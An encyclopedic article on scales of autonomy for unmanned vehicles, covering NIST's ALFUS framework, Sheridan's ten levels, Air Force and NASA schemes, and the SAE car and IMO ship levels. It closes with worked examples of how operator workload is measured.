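# Levels of autonomy for unmanned systems, measured by independence from a human operator

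## Unmanned systems, their operators and the ALFUS workshops

A level of autonomy is a rank, usually a number, a name or both, on a scale of how far a machine can do its work without a person's help. Engineers and government agencies have drawn up such scales since the 1970s for undersea vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and ground robots. The fullest attempt to cover all of them with one scheme is Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which came out of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 2003. Government engineers and military officers attended, and contractors joined later. They complained that several agencies were already grading unmanned machines, each on its own scale.

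### Unmanned system and operator

An unmanned system is a powered machine with no operator aboard that acts on the physical world to carry out assigned tasks. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*, include air, ground, surface and underwater vehicles, as well as unattended munitions and unattended ground sensors, but exclude missiles, rockets and artillery. Huang (2008) explains the wording of the definition in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I*. "Powered" excludes passive mechanisms, "physical" excludes a desktop computer running unrelated software, and "assigned tasks" excludes unwanted or uncontrollable behaviour. In Huang's account, an unmanned system, unlike a robot, need not have moving parts.

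What counts as an unmanned system depends on its use as much as its construction. A vehicle that can run with or without a driver is unmanned only while nobody is driving it from inside. The system excludes the operator but includes the control station whenever the machine needs it to reach its goals, even if the station is far bigger than the vehicle.

The operator is whoever directs, supervises or can intervene in an unmanned system from outside. Huang uses the word more narrowly, for someone who steers the machine or resolves its problems in the field. Huang's separate roles include the supervisor, who sets missions and watches progress, the teammate, who works alongside the machine, and the mechanic. Another is the bystander, such as a driver who meets an unmanned vehicle at a four-way stop and has to guess whether it will follow the rules of the road. One person may fill several of these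 roles or share one with others.

An intervention, in the broad sense, is any period or act in which the operator takes over, corrects, approves or assists. Huang again uses a narrower definition, an unanticipated human input without which a normally autonomous task would not be completed. The choice of definition affects how many interventions are counted. A vehicle that stops at every junction for a planned approval takes up much of its operator's day without a single intervention in Huang's sense.

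### Four modes of operation

ALFUS sorts the ways of running an unmanned system into four modes. Take a small tracked vehicle that has to look inside a tunnel.

Under remote control, the vehicle does nothing on its own. The operator keeps it in sight and drives it continuously, with no feedback except what they see directly. In teleoperation, the operator watches the vehicle's sensor data on a screen and either controls the tracks directly or gives the vehicle a continuous series of small goals. In the semi-autonomous mode, the vehicle works alone between contacts with the operator, who might mark a point on a map, let the vehicle drive there, then look at the pictures and mark another. In the fully autonomous mode, the operator assigns the inspection and the vehicle completes it without intervention, within a defined scope, adapting to the conditions it meets.

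Remote control and teleoperation differ in where the operator's information comes from, but the operator's workload is nearly the same because both demand constant attention. The semi-autonomous mode, by contrast, covers very different workloads, from a vehicle that needs help every few seconds to one that needs it once a day. Members of the group proposed splitting this mode into operation by permission, where the machine waits for consent, and operation by exception, where it goes ahead unless the operator objects. Huang lists the proposal among the unresolved issues.

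Another unresolved issue is scripted operation, in which a machine runs through a preloaded sequence and does not adapt to changes. Such a machine needs no human intervention during its run, but it is not fully autonomous because full autonomy requires adaptation. Huang asks whether scripting should be a fifth mode, but also notes that it does not count as a mode. The word "autonomous" can also mislead, because Huang defines autonomous operation as accomplishing a mission with or without further human interaction. Under this definition, an autonomous machine may still get plenty of help, and only a "fully autonomous" one gets none.

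### Why agencies wanted a number

NIST's *Meeting Report for the First Federal Agencies Ad Hoc Working Group Meeting* (2003) gives several reasons why the agencies wanted unmanned systems that depended less on their operators. Driving a vehicle from a distance requires sending a large amount of data back to the operator, and radio capacity is scarce. Sometimes there is no link at all, such as deep in a tunnel or when a unit must keep radio silence for stealth. An operator who has to stay near a vehicle and watch it closely is also exposed to danger and is not watching out for his own safety. The unmanned systems in the field in 2003 needed close control by highly trained people, sometimes more than one per vehicle, who could not do their own jobs meanwhile. The Department of Transportation also wanted to save money on drivers, who made up 70% of the cost of a transit route.

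The scale came from procurement. The US Army was then planning Future Combat Systems (FCS), a programme to equip its units with a networked family of new vehicles. According to Huang and colleagues, it involved the Defense Department's largest set of robotic systems that planners expected to grow more autonomous over time. Before contractors could build those machines, the Army had to write an Operational Requirements Document stating what the machines must be able to do. The next edition of that document was due that autumn. Workshop participants agreed that government contract specifications and programme evaluations, including those for FCS, would use their definitions, and they wanted benchmarks by which the government could judge the autonomy that contractors offered.

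NIST's *Fourth Workshop for the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* (2004) gives the clearest account of what contract writers hoped for. They found "semi-autonomous" useful in a specification but too broad to hold anyone to. When an Army document specifies "cold", people pretty much know what it means, and the contract writers wanted "level N" to work the same way, so that a contractor would know exactly what to build. Testers at the same meeting asked how one would check that a machine meets level N. Programme managers did not want a tool so rigid that it restricted their choices, so a single number was likely to have trouble satisfying all three groups.

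### The first meeting and its five scales

The working group first met on 18 July 2003 at NIST, with people from the Defense Department and the military research laboratories as well as from Energy and Transportation. Five existing scales were on the table:

- the Autonomous Control Levels of the Air Force Research Laboratory
- the levels in an Army Science Board study of human-robot interfaces
- behaviour levels for semi-autonomous FCS ground vehicles, from the Army's Maneuver Support Center
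- levels of robotic behaviour for FCS ground vehicles, from the joint project office for unmanned ground systems
- NIST's own levels of autonomy

The attendees agreed to none of them. Two older scales, which Huang later reproduced in a set of briefing slides, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, show why. The Army Science Board's scale runs from 0, manual remote control like that of a toy, to 10, an "autonomous conglomerate". It starts by measuring who steers and ends by measuring how many machines work together and whether one of them leads. Its example for level 4 is the cruise missile, which ALFUS would exclude from unmanned systems. The other scale, for ground vehicles, runs from basic teleoperation to combat missions with results at least as good as those of human soldiers. Its levels 6 and 7 both describe cross-country driving in complex terrain with limited intervention,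 and differ mainly in that a level 7 vehicle also tracks moving objects and drives at full speed.

Level 5 is reasoning about complex missions on the Science Board's scale but simple obstacle avoidance on the ground-vehicle scale. A contract that specified "level 5" would have been ambiguous unless it cited the scale.

The slide with the ground-vehicle scale includes a caveat that the same behaviour may receive a different level in different terrain. The level therefore combines at least two quantities, how much help the vehicle gets and how difficult its surroundings are, and a reader cannot recover either from the level alone.

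Participants at the meeting also disagreed about whether to use numbers at all. Some preferred named modes, like the four in the Defense Department's plan for ground robots. They argued that numbers suggest equal steps, but a machine does not gain capability that way. Others answered that the users were soldiers, who relate better to numbers. The group chose a simple scale from 0 or 1 to 10, with a more detailed specification underneath for engineers and testers. The objection to numbers was sound, and five years later Huang still had to warn that the levels are not linear and that large leaps may separate the high ones, where the technology is not ready.

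Doug Gage of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency suggested replacing the single score with a vector, or set of scores, and this idea shaped the rest of the work. NIST illustrated it with a hypothetical patrol vehicle that might rate 5 for mobility, 3 for reconnaissance and 4 for communication. Another participant proposed three dimensions: task complexity, adaptability to the environment and level of human interaction. More than twenty people were too many to write a draft together, so the participants gave the job to six people, who had about two months to do it. The six came from the Departments of Energy and Transportation, NIST, the Army's vehicle research centre, the Naval Research Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

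### The definition of autonomy and the three axes

At the first meeting, someone proposed defining autonomy as a measure of the decisions a vehicle makes. The group eventually defined autonomy in ALFUS more broadly, as an unmanned system's own integrated ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve the goals assigned by its operator or another system. Huang and colleagues called these seven abilities "root autonomous capabilities" and left open whether learning and building an internal model of the world belong on the list.

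The last part of the definition matters most. A dictionary that Huang cites defines autonomy as the quality of being self-governing. An ALFUS machine is not self-governing, because it gets its goals from outside and chooses only how to achieve them.

Three axes then describe how much of this ability a given machine has:

- Mission complexity scores how hard the assigned task is.
- Environmental complexity scores how hard the surroundings make the task.
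- Human independence scores how little the operator has to do.

A system's contextual autonomous capability is a description of it by all three together. The group usually argued for having three with the example of a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without anyone touching it. A scale that measured only human involvement would rank it near the top, where nobody thinks it belongs. Huang describes the contrast as "human-less operation vs. human-like performance", with the washing machine as an example of the first and a scouting mission as an example of the second.

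In 2003, workshop attendees asked whether mission success rate, response time and precision should count toward a machine's level of autonomy. These measures did not get an axis in the framework, but Huang and colleagues discuss performance under the heading of a "hidden" or fourth axis.

### From seventeen workshops to two volumes

At the second workshop, on 11 September 2003 at Baltimore-Washington airport, the group decided to publish a vocabulary first and to aim the first version of the framework at FCS. At the third, in November, the group identified measures for the axes. It published version 1.0 of the vocabulary in January 2004.

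By the fourth workshop, in Huntsville, Alabama, in February 2004, each axis had its own subgroup. The members tried their scheme on a deliberately simple example, an autonomous lawn mower. Kerry Pavek, who worked on requirements for the Army, showed how a user would write requirements for the mower, and Bob Smith of the Air Force Research Laboratory used the group's measures to write a specification in the style of the Air Force scale. NIST took this as a sign that the two approaches were consistent at a conceptual level. Participants also raised, but did not answer, the question of whether a machine that efficiently executes a plan people prepared in advance has a higher level of autonomy than one that plans as it goes but performs worse.

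The group also worried that new measures might add costs by forcing programmes already under way, especially FCS, to rewrite their specifications and reopen their contracts. It thought generic measures would help such programmes more than disrupt them, but recorded in its minutes that the point needed further input. It then decided to invite the FCS lead systems integrator, the contractor team that ran the programme for the Army. The team's members on the ALFUS rolls came mostly from Boeing and SAIC, and they joined at the fifth workshop, in Atlanta in May 2004. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of what makes a mission or an environment complex lean toward military situations because of the early focus on FCS.

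After that, the workshops moved among Army, Navy and Air Force sites, and at first there were three or four a year. At the sixteenth, in Idaho Falls in April 2007, the members agreed to publish what they had and keep developing it. The seventeenth met at NIST that August. Volume II, which contains the three axes and their measures, appeared in December 2007. Version 2.0 of Volume I, the vocabulary, followed in October 2008.

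### What "level of autonomy" came to mean

The meaning of "level of autonomy" changed between the first workshop and Volume II, as Huang and colleagues record in an appendix of historical notes. In 2003 the group defined the term by the whole three-axis model, which covered the mission, the environment and the operator. It later adopted the convention that level of autonomy refers only to the human independence axis, and renamed the three-axis concept "contextual autonomous capability". By 2008 Huang treated level of autonomy and human independence as equivalent.

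The group also made two smaller changes. It renamed the operator axis, originally "human-robot interaction", because more interaction meant less autonomy and the group wanted all three scores to rise together. It also replaced environmental "difficulty" with "complexity", because difficulty seemed too subjective.

Narrowing "autonomy" to independence from a human operator was sensible, because most people already used the word that way and one meaning is easier to measure than three. But the change moves a washing machine from a low level of autonomy under the 2003 meaning, which took its simple task and surroundings into account, to a high level of autonomy with a low contextual autonomous capability. The framework still distinguishes the washing machine from a scout vehicle if all three scores are reported together. However, people tend to quote a number from 0 to 10 on its own, and the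 level alone makes the washing machine look highly autonomous, which is the result the group created its three axes to avoid.

The old meaning did not disappear entirely, either. Huang's slides, which mention events of January 2008 and so date from then or later, still include a line marked "Autonomy Level" from 0 to 10, along which human involvement falls while the mission and environment get harder. Anyone who reads an ALFUS level in a document therefore has to find out which of the two meanings its writer intended.

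### After NIST

In January 2008 the group became the AS-4D committee on performance measures for unmanned systems at SAE International, a society that writes engineering standards for vehicles and aerospace. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Workshops* (2010) lists the committee's first meeting, in San Antonio, as the eighteenth workshop, and later workshops as part of the committee's twice-yearly sessions. In 2009 the Defense Department cancelled FCS, the customer that had set the first deadline.

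The ALFUS vocabulary remained in an SAE document after the programme ended. SAE International's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2013) carried the terms of both NIST volumes into a recommended practice, which SAE reaffirmed in April 2019 and gave the status "Stabilized" in June 2025. Under the classification that SAE International (2011) announced, a stabilized document is frozen at its last active revision. The document covers only terminology, not the scoring procedure of Volume II. The committee now responsible for it works mainly on message formats between unmanned systems and their parts. When the engineering company ARA announced a new chair for SAE's unmanned-systems steering group, it named two committees under that group, neither of them concerned with performance measures, so AS-4D seems to have lapsed.

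Elsewhere the ALFUS terms have mostly fallen out of use. In 2008 Huang pointed to several standards from ASTM, another standards body, that had adopted or cited them. One, the *Standard Guide for Unmanned Undersea Vehicles (UUV) Autonomy and Control* (2006), gave a vehicle separate levels of autonomy for situational awareness, decision-making and planning, and external interactions, without combining the three. ASTM withdrew it in 2015 without a replacement. Another, the *Standard Terminology for Evaluating Response Robot Capabilities*, has newer editions. The 2023 edition keeps a three-part definition of human-robot interaction close to Huang's but has no entry for autonomy, human independence or level of autonomy.

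One current standard still uses the ALFUS terms as a set, and nobody is revising it. The more widely used definition of autonomy today comes from the international robotics vocabulary, where ISO (2021) defines it as the ability to perform intended tasks, based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. In a note, ISO adds that the degree of autonomy can be evaluated by the quality of decision-making and by independence from the human. ISO has kept both the definition and the note in its draft of the next edition. ALFUS also measures independence from the human, under another name, but it never had a separate axis for the quality of the machine's decisions.

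## Scales that divide the work between human and machine

The simplest autonomy scale is an ordered list in which each level divides a job between the human and the machine, with the machine's share growing at higher levels. Such a list needs no formula or axes, which is probably why engineers keep writing new ones. The best-known list has ten levels and comes from undersea work in the 1970s.

### Ten ways to make one decision

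Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors, and how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. Their table of levels filled three pages, but most later writers quote a shorter version. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (2003), reprint one from Sheridan's 1992 book on telerobotics.

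Suppose a drone is photographing flood damage when a headwind drains its battery faster than planned. It cannot get home, so someone or something has to choose where it lands. The ten levels divide that choice as follows:

1. The drone offers no help. The operator reads the battery gauge, studies the map, picks a spot and flies there.
2. The drone lists every landing site within range.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
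4. It recommends one, a school playing field.
5. It recommends the field and flies there if the operator approves.
6. It announces the field and flies there unless the operator vetoes the plan within, say, twenty seconds.
7. It flies to the field without asking and always reports afterwards.
8. It flies there and reports only if the operator asks.
9. It flies there and reports only if its software rates the landing worth reporting.
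10. It chooses, flies and lands, and ignores the operator altogether.

Proud and colleagues pointed out that levels 2 to 4 describe who makes the decision and levels 5 to 9 describe how the machine carries it out, while levels 1 and 10 are the extremes of both. The list therefore joins two scales end to end, which works only for machines that reach the end of the first scale before starting on the second. However, a drone that offers three sites, and flies to the nearest if the operator has not answered after twenty seconds, belongs at both level 3 and level 6.

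The steps also change different things. From level 4 to 5, the operator hands over the flying but keeps the decision. From level 5 to 6, the drone stops waiting for approval and goes ahead unless the operator intervenes, so an operator who has looked away no longer holds it back. In ALFUS terms, level 5 is operation by permission and level 6 is operation by exception. From level 7 to 9, the flight stays exactly the same and the operator's workload barely changes, but the operator knows less about what happened.

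Level 6 also doesn't specify how long the operator has to veto an action, which can matter more than the level itself. Twenty seconds is long enough to look at a map, but a drone that allows only half a second is in practice a level 7 drone, even though it qualifies for level 6. Near the bottom of the scale, a level 2 drone can require more effort from its operator than a level 1 drone if its list of forty landing sites takes longer to read than the map.

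### Splitting the list into four stages

All ten levels describe a single choice, which is only part of the drone's work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. For the drone, these are measuring the charge and the wind, working out how far it can still fly, choosing the site, and flying the approach. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. A drone might measure, calculate and fly by itself but leave the choice of site entirely to its operator. Such a drone doesn't fit well on the ten-level list, because at level 1 the human does everything and at level 2 the computer already proposes the options.

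Frost, Goebel and Celaya (2012) explain in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications* that only one of the four stages, decision, received numbered levels, which are Sheridan's ten. Parasuraman and colleagues expected technology to change the other three stages, and they had little research on how automating those stages affects people. A designer can therefore rate a drone's analysis as "high" or "low" but cannot assign it a numbered level.

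Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers choose how much to automate, not to grade finished machines. The designer proposes a level for each stage and first checks how it would affect the operator: mental workload, awareness of the situation, the temptation to stop watching, and the loss of skills the operator no longer uses. The designer then considers the machine's reliability and the harm its decisions and actions could cause. The method gives no rules for picking a level and no guidance on how to weight the criteria, as Frost and colleagues note, so two careful designers could follow it and automate different things.

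### The Air Force's chart

The Air Force Research Laboratory built its scale for a different customer. According to the Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), a Pentagon programme on fixed-wing aircraft needed a measure of autonomy in 2000, and the laboratory's Autonomous Control Levels were the response. Bruce Clough, who kept autonomy apart from intelligence, described the work in a paper titled *Metrics, Schmetrics!*

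According to Frost and colleagues, the team first tried a scheme from Los Alamos National Laboratory that rated simple robots on six levels for three abilities: moving, acquiring energy and protecting themselves. The scheme was broad enough to plot an ant, a toaster and a human on the same chart, but the team found it inadequate for unmanned aircraft. The team then combined parts of it with work from Draper Laboratory and ideas of its own. The first version had three axes, which failed to separate important issues, so the team moved to four.

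The four columns are observe, orient, decide and act. They come from the military strategist John Boyd, who described combat as a race between opponents to get through this loop first. *The Autonomy Question*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that the team looked for measures in research on human performance because machines were to replace humans. Boyd's four steps resemble the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues but add feedback, so a decision may lead to a new observation before it leads to any action.

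The chart has eleven levels, and its columns let an assessor consider separately what the aircraft perceives, how it analyses that, what it decides and what it does. At level 0 a remote pilot flies the aircraft, so the "decide" column is empty. At level 10 the aircraft is completely autonomous.

The Department of Defense used a simpler version with one label per level:

| Level | Label |
|---|---|
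| 1 | Remotely guided |
| 2 | Real-time health and diagnosis |
| 3 | Adapts to failures and flight conditions |
| 4 | Replans its route on board |
| 5 | Group coordination |
| 6 | Group tactical replanning |
| 7 | Group tactical goals |
| 8 | Distributed control |
| 9 | Group strategic goals |
| 10 | Fully autonomous swarms |

The department plotted six aircraft against these levels by year, as a trend running from 1955 to 2025. Three of them, the Pioneer, the Predator and the Global Hawk, had already flown in military operations. The other three were combat aircraft still in development: one for the Air Force, one for the Navy, and an armed rotorcraft for the Army. The department was using the scale to forecast, and it expected unmanned aircraft to take on weapon delivery only as their autonomy rose, because such missions require many decisions in a short time.

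The lower levels measure how well one aircraft copes by itself, but every label from level 5 up describes aircraft working as a group. A drone that surveyed a coastline alone for a month without contact with its operator could therefore not get past level 4, while three drones that needed a good deal of supervision might reach level 5 by coordinating with one another. The Army Science Board's scale makes the same shift from individual performance to teamwork.

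Frost and colleagues report that an Army simulation directorate found the chart useful for fairly large aircraft on Air Force missions but had to adapt it for small tactical drones in cities. The Army analysts wrote questions for particular levels and columns to give assessors something definite to check before awarding a level.

The same roadmap has a second numbered scale, which runs in the opposite direction. It belongs to the Tactical Control System, software for operating unmanned aircraft from the ground. At level 1, a ground station receives imagery second-hand, and at level 5 it has full control of the aircraft from take-off to landing. On the roadmap's first scale, thirteen pages earlier, a level 5 aircraft coordinates with a group.

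### NASA rates the functions, one by one

Proud and colleagues, at NASA's Johnson Space Center, started from the problem of designing a prototype flight manager, called SMART, for the Orbital Space Plane, a planned successor to the Space Shuttle for carrying crews. Some missions would have no crew aboard, such as launching the vehicle empty to meet a space station as a rescue craft. In the Apollo and Shuttle programmes, NASA had left most decisions to controllers on the ground. According to Huang and Messina's *ALFUS 3rd Workshop Summary* (2003), a shuttle crew that lost contact with them had to search through a stack of paper.

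The NASA team searched the literature up to 2002 for a way to decide how autonomous a new vehicle should be. It found only tests for finished machines, such as obstacle courses, and a general assumption that complete autonomy was the goal. Frost and colleagues report that reviewers for the National Academy of Sciences had also complained that engineers lacked tools for dividing functions between machines and people.

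The team's answer was to stop rating vehicles and rate functions. It broke flight management into small jobs, such as predicting propellant use or choosing a landing site, and sorted each into one of Boyd's four categories. Each category got its own scale of eight levels. The scales for deciding and acting look like this:

| Level | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human ranks the options alone | Only the human can carry out the decision |
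| 2 | The human ranks them, with the computer as a tool | The human carries it out, with the computer as a backup |
| 3 | Both rank them, and the human's ranking takes priority | The computer acts after the human approves |
| 4 | Both rank them, and the computer's ranking takes priority | The human has a fixed time to veto |
| 5 | The computer ranks them and displays all results with reasons | The human has a time to veto that depends on the situation |
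| 6 | The computer displays a shorter list with reasons | The computer acts, informs the human and allows a later override |
| 7 | The computer displays a shorter list without reasons | As at 6, but the computer informs the human only if the context requires it |
| 8 | The computer displays nothing | The computer acts and allows no human interaction |

Approval before action is level 5 on Sheridan's list and level 3 in the "act" column here. But the columns separate the two subjects that Sheridan's list combines, so a function that recommends a landing site and a function that commands the landing no longer have to fit on one list.

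To pick a level for a function, designers, programmers and operators answer a questionnaire of 35 questions, most on a five-point scale. The first part covers trust, including how likely a situation is that the designers did not foresee, whether a person could understand the function well enough to know when to override it and come up with a better answer, and whether the same inputs would always give the same output. The second part covers costs and benefits, including the expected lines of code, the time available for the job, the danger to the crew and how much the job would bore a human. The team worded some questions so that "high" counts toward autonomy and others so that it counts against, which makes it harder for respondents to steer toward the answer they want.

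A spreadsheet weights the answers and produces two numbers, a trust limit and a cost-benefit limit. The recommended level is the lower of the two:

recommended level = min(trust limit, cost-benefit limit)

An early version merged everything into one score. The team dropped it because a function that people do not trust should not gain autonomy just because it is cheap to automate, and a trusted function should not gain it if automation costs more than it is worth. Taking the minimum also shows designers what to work on. If trust is the lower limit, they can test the function more and train its users. If cost is the lower limit, they can simplify the software.

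The results for an abort on the launch pad show the method at work:

| Function | Category | Trust limit | Cost-benefit limit | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for an abort | Observe | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Evaluate the situation | Orient | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Decide whether to abort | Decide | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
| Carry out the abort | Act | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

A single emergency, lasting perhaps seconds, gets four levels. Scores across the whole vehicle range much more widely, from 2.88 for diagnosing the effects of a degraded system in orbit to 6.87 for commanding an engine burn during ascent. Proud and colleagues published scores for 137 functions (the workshop minutes two months later give the number as 135), and none reached level 7. The team had concluded that full autonomy is often impractical, and called the word "autonomous" dangerous because people take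 it to mean that the computer does everything.

The decimals are less reliable than the method. The team had not yet calibrated the spreadsheet, so nobody had checked that an output of 5 corresponds to level 5 on the matching scale. Proud and colleagues said the numbers could show only that one function leans toward more autonomy than another. They do not discuss why 29 of the 30 "observe" functions have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, or why no "orient" function has one above 6.00. These look like ceilings in the scoring formula rather than separate judgements that happened to agree.

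Proud and colleagues report that decisions tend to be the least autonomous part of each flight phase, and attribute this to NASA's long habit of leaving decisions to people. Their scores for ascent do not support the finding, since the six "decide" functions average about 5.7 and the three "observe" functions all score 4.00. But comparing scores between columns may neither confirm nor contradict it, because, as the team warned, a 5 in one column does not have the same costs or training requirements as a 5 in another.

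Huang and Messina report that the team's managers still wanted a single figure, so that they could announce "my vehicle is a 5", and asked the developers for a shortcut, but the developers resisted. There was no obvious shortcut, since an average would hide the 2.88 and the lowest score alone would make a vehicle that handles most of its ascent look barely automated.

### Cars and ships

Two more scales now come up when governments regulate vehicles. SAE International's J3016 grades driving automation in cars from 0 to 5. RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* dates it to 2014 and says such levels set expectations for testing, licensing and liability. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines four degrees of autonomy for ships.

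In the 2021 edition of J3016, each step up turns on a different question:

- From 0 to 1, the car takes over either steering or speed for a sustained period. Warnings and momentary emergency braking do not count.
- From 1 to 2, it takes over both, while the driver keeps watching the road.
- From 2 to 3, the car also takes over watching the road and responding to it, and the driver must be ready to take control on request.
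- From 3 to 4, the car has to bring itself to a safe state when something goes wrong, even if nobody responds.
- From 4 to 5, the limits on where and when the system can drive disappear.

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most to the person in the driving seat, who may stop watching the road only from level 3. The step from level 4 to level 5 does not change the division of work. A level 4 car already drives without human help wherever it is designed to, so a shuttle on one fixed route and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be level 4. A level 5 car drives without help everywhere that a human could reasonably drive. In ALFUS terms, the list measures human independence up to level 4 and the environment after that.

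J3016 is a voluntary recommended practice, but regulators give its levels legal force by using them in their own rules. California's rules define autonomous vehicles as those at levels 3, 4 and 5, and the federal order on crash reporting, first issued in 2021, distinguishes level 2 systems from those at level 3 and above. Whether a system is classed as level 2 or level 3 can therefore determine which permits a company needs and which crashes it has to report.

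The IMO's degrees are based on where the people are. At degree one, seafarers aboard run the ship with help from automated processes. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers aboard can take over. Degree three is also remote control, but with nobody aboard. At degree four, the ship's operating system decides what to do by itself.

A ship can move from degree two to degree three without any change to the machine or to the work of the person controlling it from shore. The only necessary change is that the crew leaves, which makes the ship an unmanned system. The degrees also do not cover a ship that makes its own decisions with a full crew standing by, which seems a likely way to introduce the technology. The IMO described the degrees as non-hierarchical and noted that a ship might operate at more than one of them during a single voyage.

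The IMO's scale for autonomous ships has weaker legal status than the car levels and imposes no duty on shipowners. The IMO drew it up in 2018 for a review of how its existing treaties would apply to such ships, which it finished in 2021. The IMO is developing binding rules separately. Its timetable put the adoption of a voluntary code in May 2026 and the start of a mandatory one in January 2032.

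### Unequal steps

The objection from the first ALFUS meeting, that numbered levels imply equal steps, applies to all of these lists. Huang and Messina record that cost rises much more between the top levels than between the bottom ones, and give this as NASA's reason for working function by function.

Unequal steps between levels matter when someone averages ratings. Suppose two vehicles each have two functions rated on NASA's eight levels. The first vehicle's functions are at 2 and 8, which average 5. The second vehicle's are both at 6, so it averages 6 and looks more autonomous. If the top level is renumbered from 8 to 14 to reflect the bigger steps at the top, and levels 1 to 6 are unchanged, the levels stay in the same order. But the first vehicle now averages 8 and ranks above the second, which still averages 6. The list gives no reason to prefer either set of numbers.

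Proud and colleagues tried to keep the size of each step roughly consistent across their four columns, and they told users to read a level against the whole scale rather than by itself. But they also suggested averaging several users' questionnaire results to cancel out personal bias, which is valid only if the steps are equal.

### One vehicle at several levels

The second weakness is that a list gives each vehicle one level, while most vehicles operate at several. The level can differ between functions, as the launch-pad abort shows, and it can change over time. A drone might fly to its patrol area at one level, search at another and wait for approval before doing anything irreversible. The U.S. Air Force has described a future "flexible autonomy" in which control of a task, a subsystem or a whole vehicle passes back and forth between an airman and the machine as circumstances change. Even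 in 2002 the Department of Defense expected to need adjustable levels, because the rules for using force differ between a peacekeeping mission and a war.

Car engineers use J3016 to grade the feature that is switched on, so the same car can be at level 1 on a country road, with only its cruise control running, and at level 3 in a motorway jam. "A level 3 car" is shorthand for a car with at least one level 3 feature, though it may be driven at level 0 most of the time.

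Some people in aviation have drawn similar conclusions. The *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper* recommends describing automation by the specific system, task and operating context. Newman (2020), in the vertical-flight trade article *Coming to Terms*, goes further and calls the phrase "levels of autonomy" unsound, citing aviation's several rival scales, including ALFUS.

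Other proposals keep numbered levels but give each vehicle several ratings. The Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) proposes that the Air Force rate three groups of functions from 1 to 5: core functions such as flying and navigating, mission functions such as managing sensors and releasing weapons, and teaming functions for working with other aircraft. The Pentagon's existing categories sort unmanned aircraft by size, weight and altitude, as the institute's Heather Penney told Air & Space Forces Magazine, and do not assess autonomy. Under the institute's scheme, the drone that surveys a coastline alone would score low on teaming but could still score high on the other functions, a fairer rating than it would get on the Air Force Research Laboratory's chart.

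These scales record the kind of help a machine needs but not the amount, even when they describe an aircraft more fully by using three numbers instead of one, or more fully still by using 137. For example, two drones that wait for approval before they act are both at level 5 on Sheridan's list. If one asks twice a day and the other every thirty seconds, a single operator could supervise a dozen drones like the first but would struggle with two like the second.

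## Measuring how much the operator does

The human independence axis of ALFUS can separate two drones that share a level on Sheridan's list, because it scores the amount of work the operator does. Huang and colleagues give it five metrics:

| Metric | What the assessor records | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention time | The operator's time interacting with the machine, divided by mission time | From just above 0% to 100% |
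| Planning | The part of the mission plan that people prepared in advance | 0% to 100% |
| Level of orders | The level of command at which the operator directs the machine | Seven steps, from moving an actuator to assigning a mission |
| Workload | How hard the operator has to work | Low, medium, high |
| Communication | How well the machine chooses what to communicate, and to whom | Seven steps, from leaving the choice to people to negotiating with the right ones |

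They also propose Sheridan's ten levels as a possible sixth metric, "robotic independence", but leave it for further study. According to NIST's *ALFUS Workshop #5 Notes and Discussions* (2004), participants already had doubts about using Sheridan's list to describe this axis because the list covers only part of the interaction between operator and machine.

### A 60-minute inspection flight

Suppose a drone spends 60 minutes photographing the underside of a road bridge. It flies by itself except for 9 minutes, when the operator takes over to steer it around cables. The operator's share of the mission time is 9/60, or 15%.

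Huang and colleagues sort such percentages into bands, and each band also describes how people direct the machine:

| Operator's share of the time | How people direct the machine | ALFUS level |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching zero | It works on its own and negotiates with the appropriate people | 10 |
| 6% to 35% | They set strategic goals, and it informs them | 7 to 9 |
| 36% to 65% | They set tactical goals and approve its decisions | 4 to 6 |
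| 66% to 95% | They make the decisions and set waypoints | 1 to 3 |
| No figure | Remote control | 0 |

At 15%, the bridge flight falls in the band for levels 7 to 9. But if the operator planned the flight by marking waypoints on a map, it falls in levels 1 to 3 in the second column. Huang and colleagues leave users to choose the level in such cases.

The 15% also depends on what counts as the operator's time. Huang and colleagues call the metric "intervention" but describe it as time spent interacting, which they suggest could be split into operating the controls, monitoring, and acquiring sensor data. On that reading, time spent watching the drone counts. Huang and Messina record that participants at the third workshop also wanted to include time spent programming a machine before the mission and sifting through its data afterwards.

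Suppose the operator of the bridge drone also spent 30 minutes programming the route beforehand, watched the drone's video closely for 24 minutes, and spent 45 minutes sorting the photographs afterwards.

| What counts | Calculation | Share | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 9/60 | 15% | 7 to 9 |
| Steering and monitoring | 33/60 | 55% | 4 to 6 |
| Steering, preparation and sorting, over flight time | 84/60 | 140% | None |
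| Steering, preparation and sorting, over total time | 84/135 | 62% | 4 to 6 |
| Everything, over total time | 108/135 | 80% | 1 to 3 |

The same flight can therefore fall in any of the three middle bands. The impossible 140% comes from including ground work in the numerator while the denominator still covers only flight time. A company that wants to know how much staff time an inspection takes needs the last row, since this one took 108 minutes of work. An engineer improving the drone's obstacle avoidance learns more from the first row.

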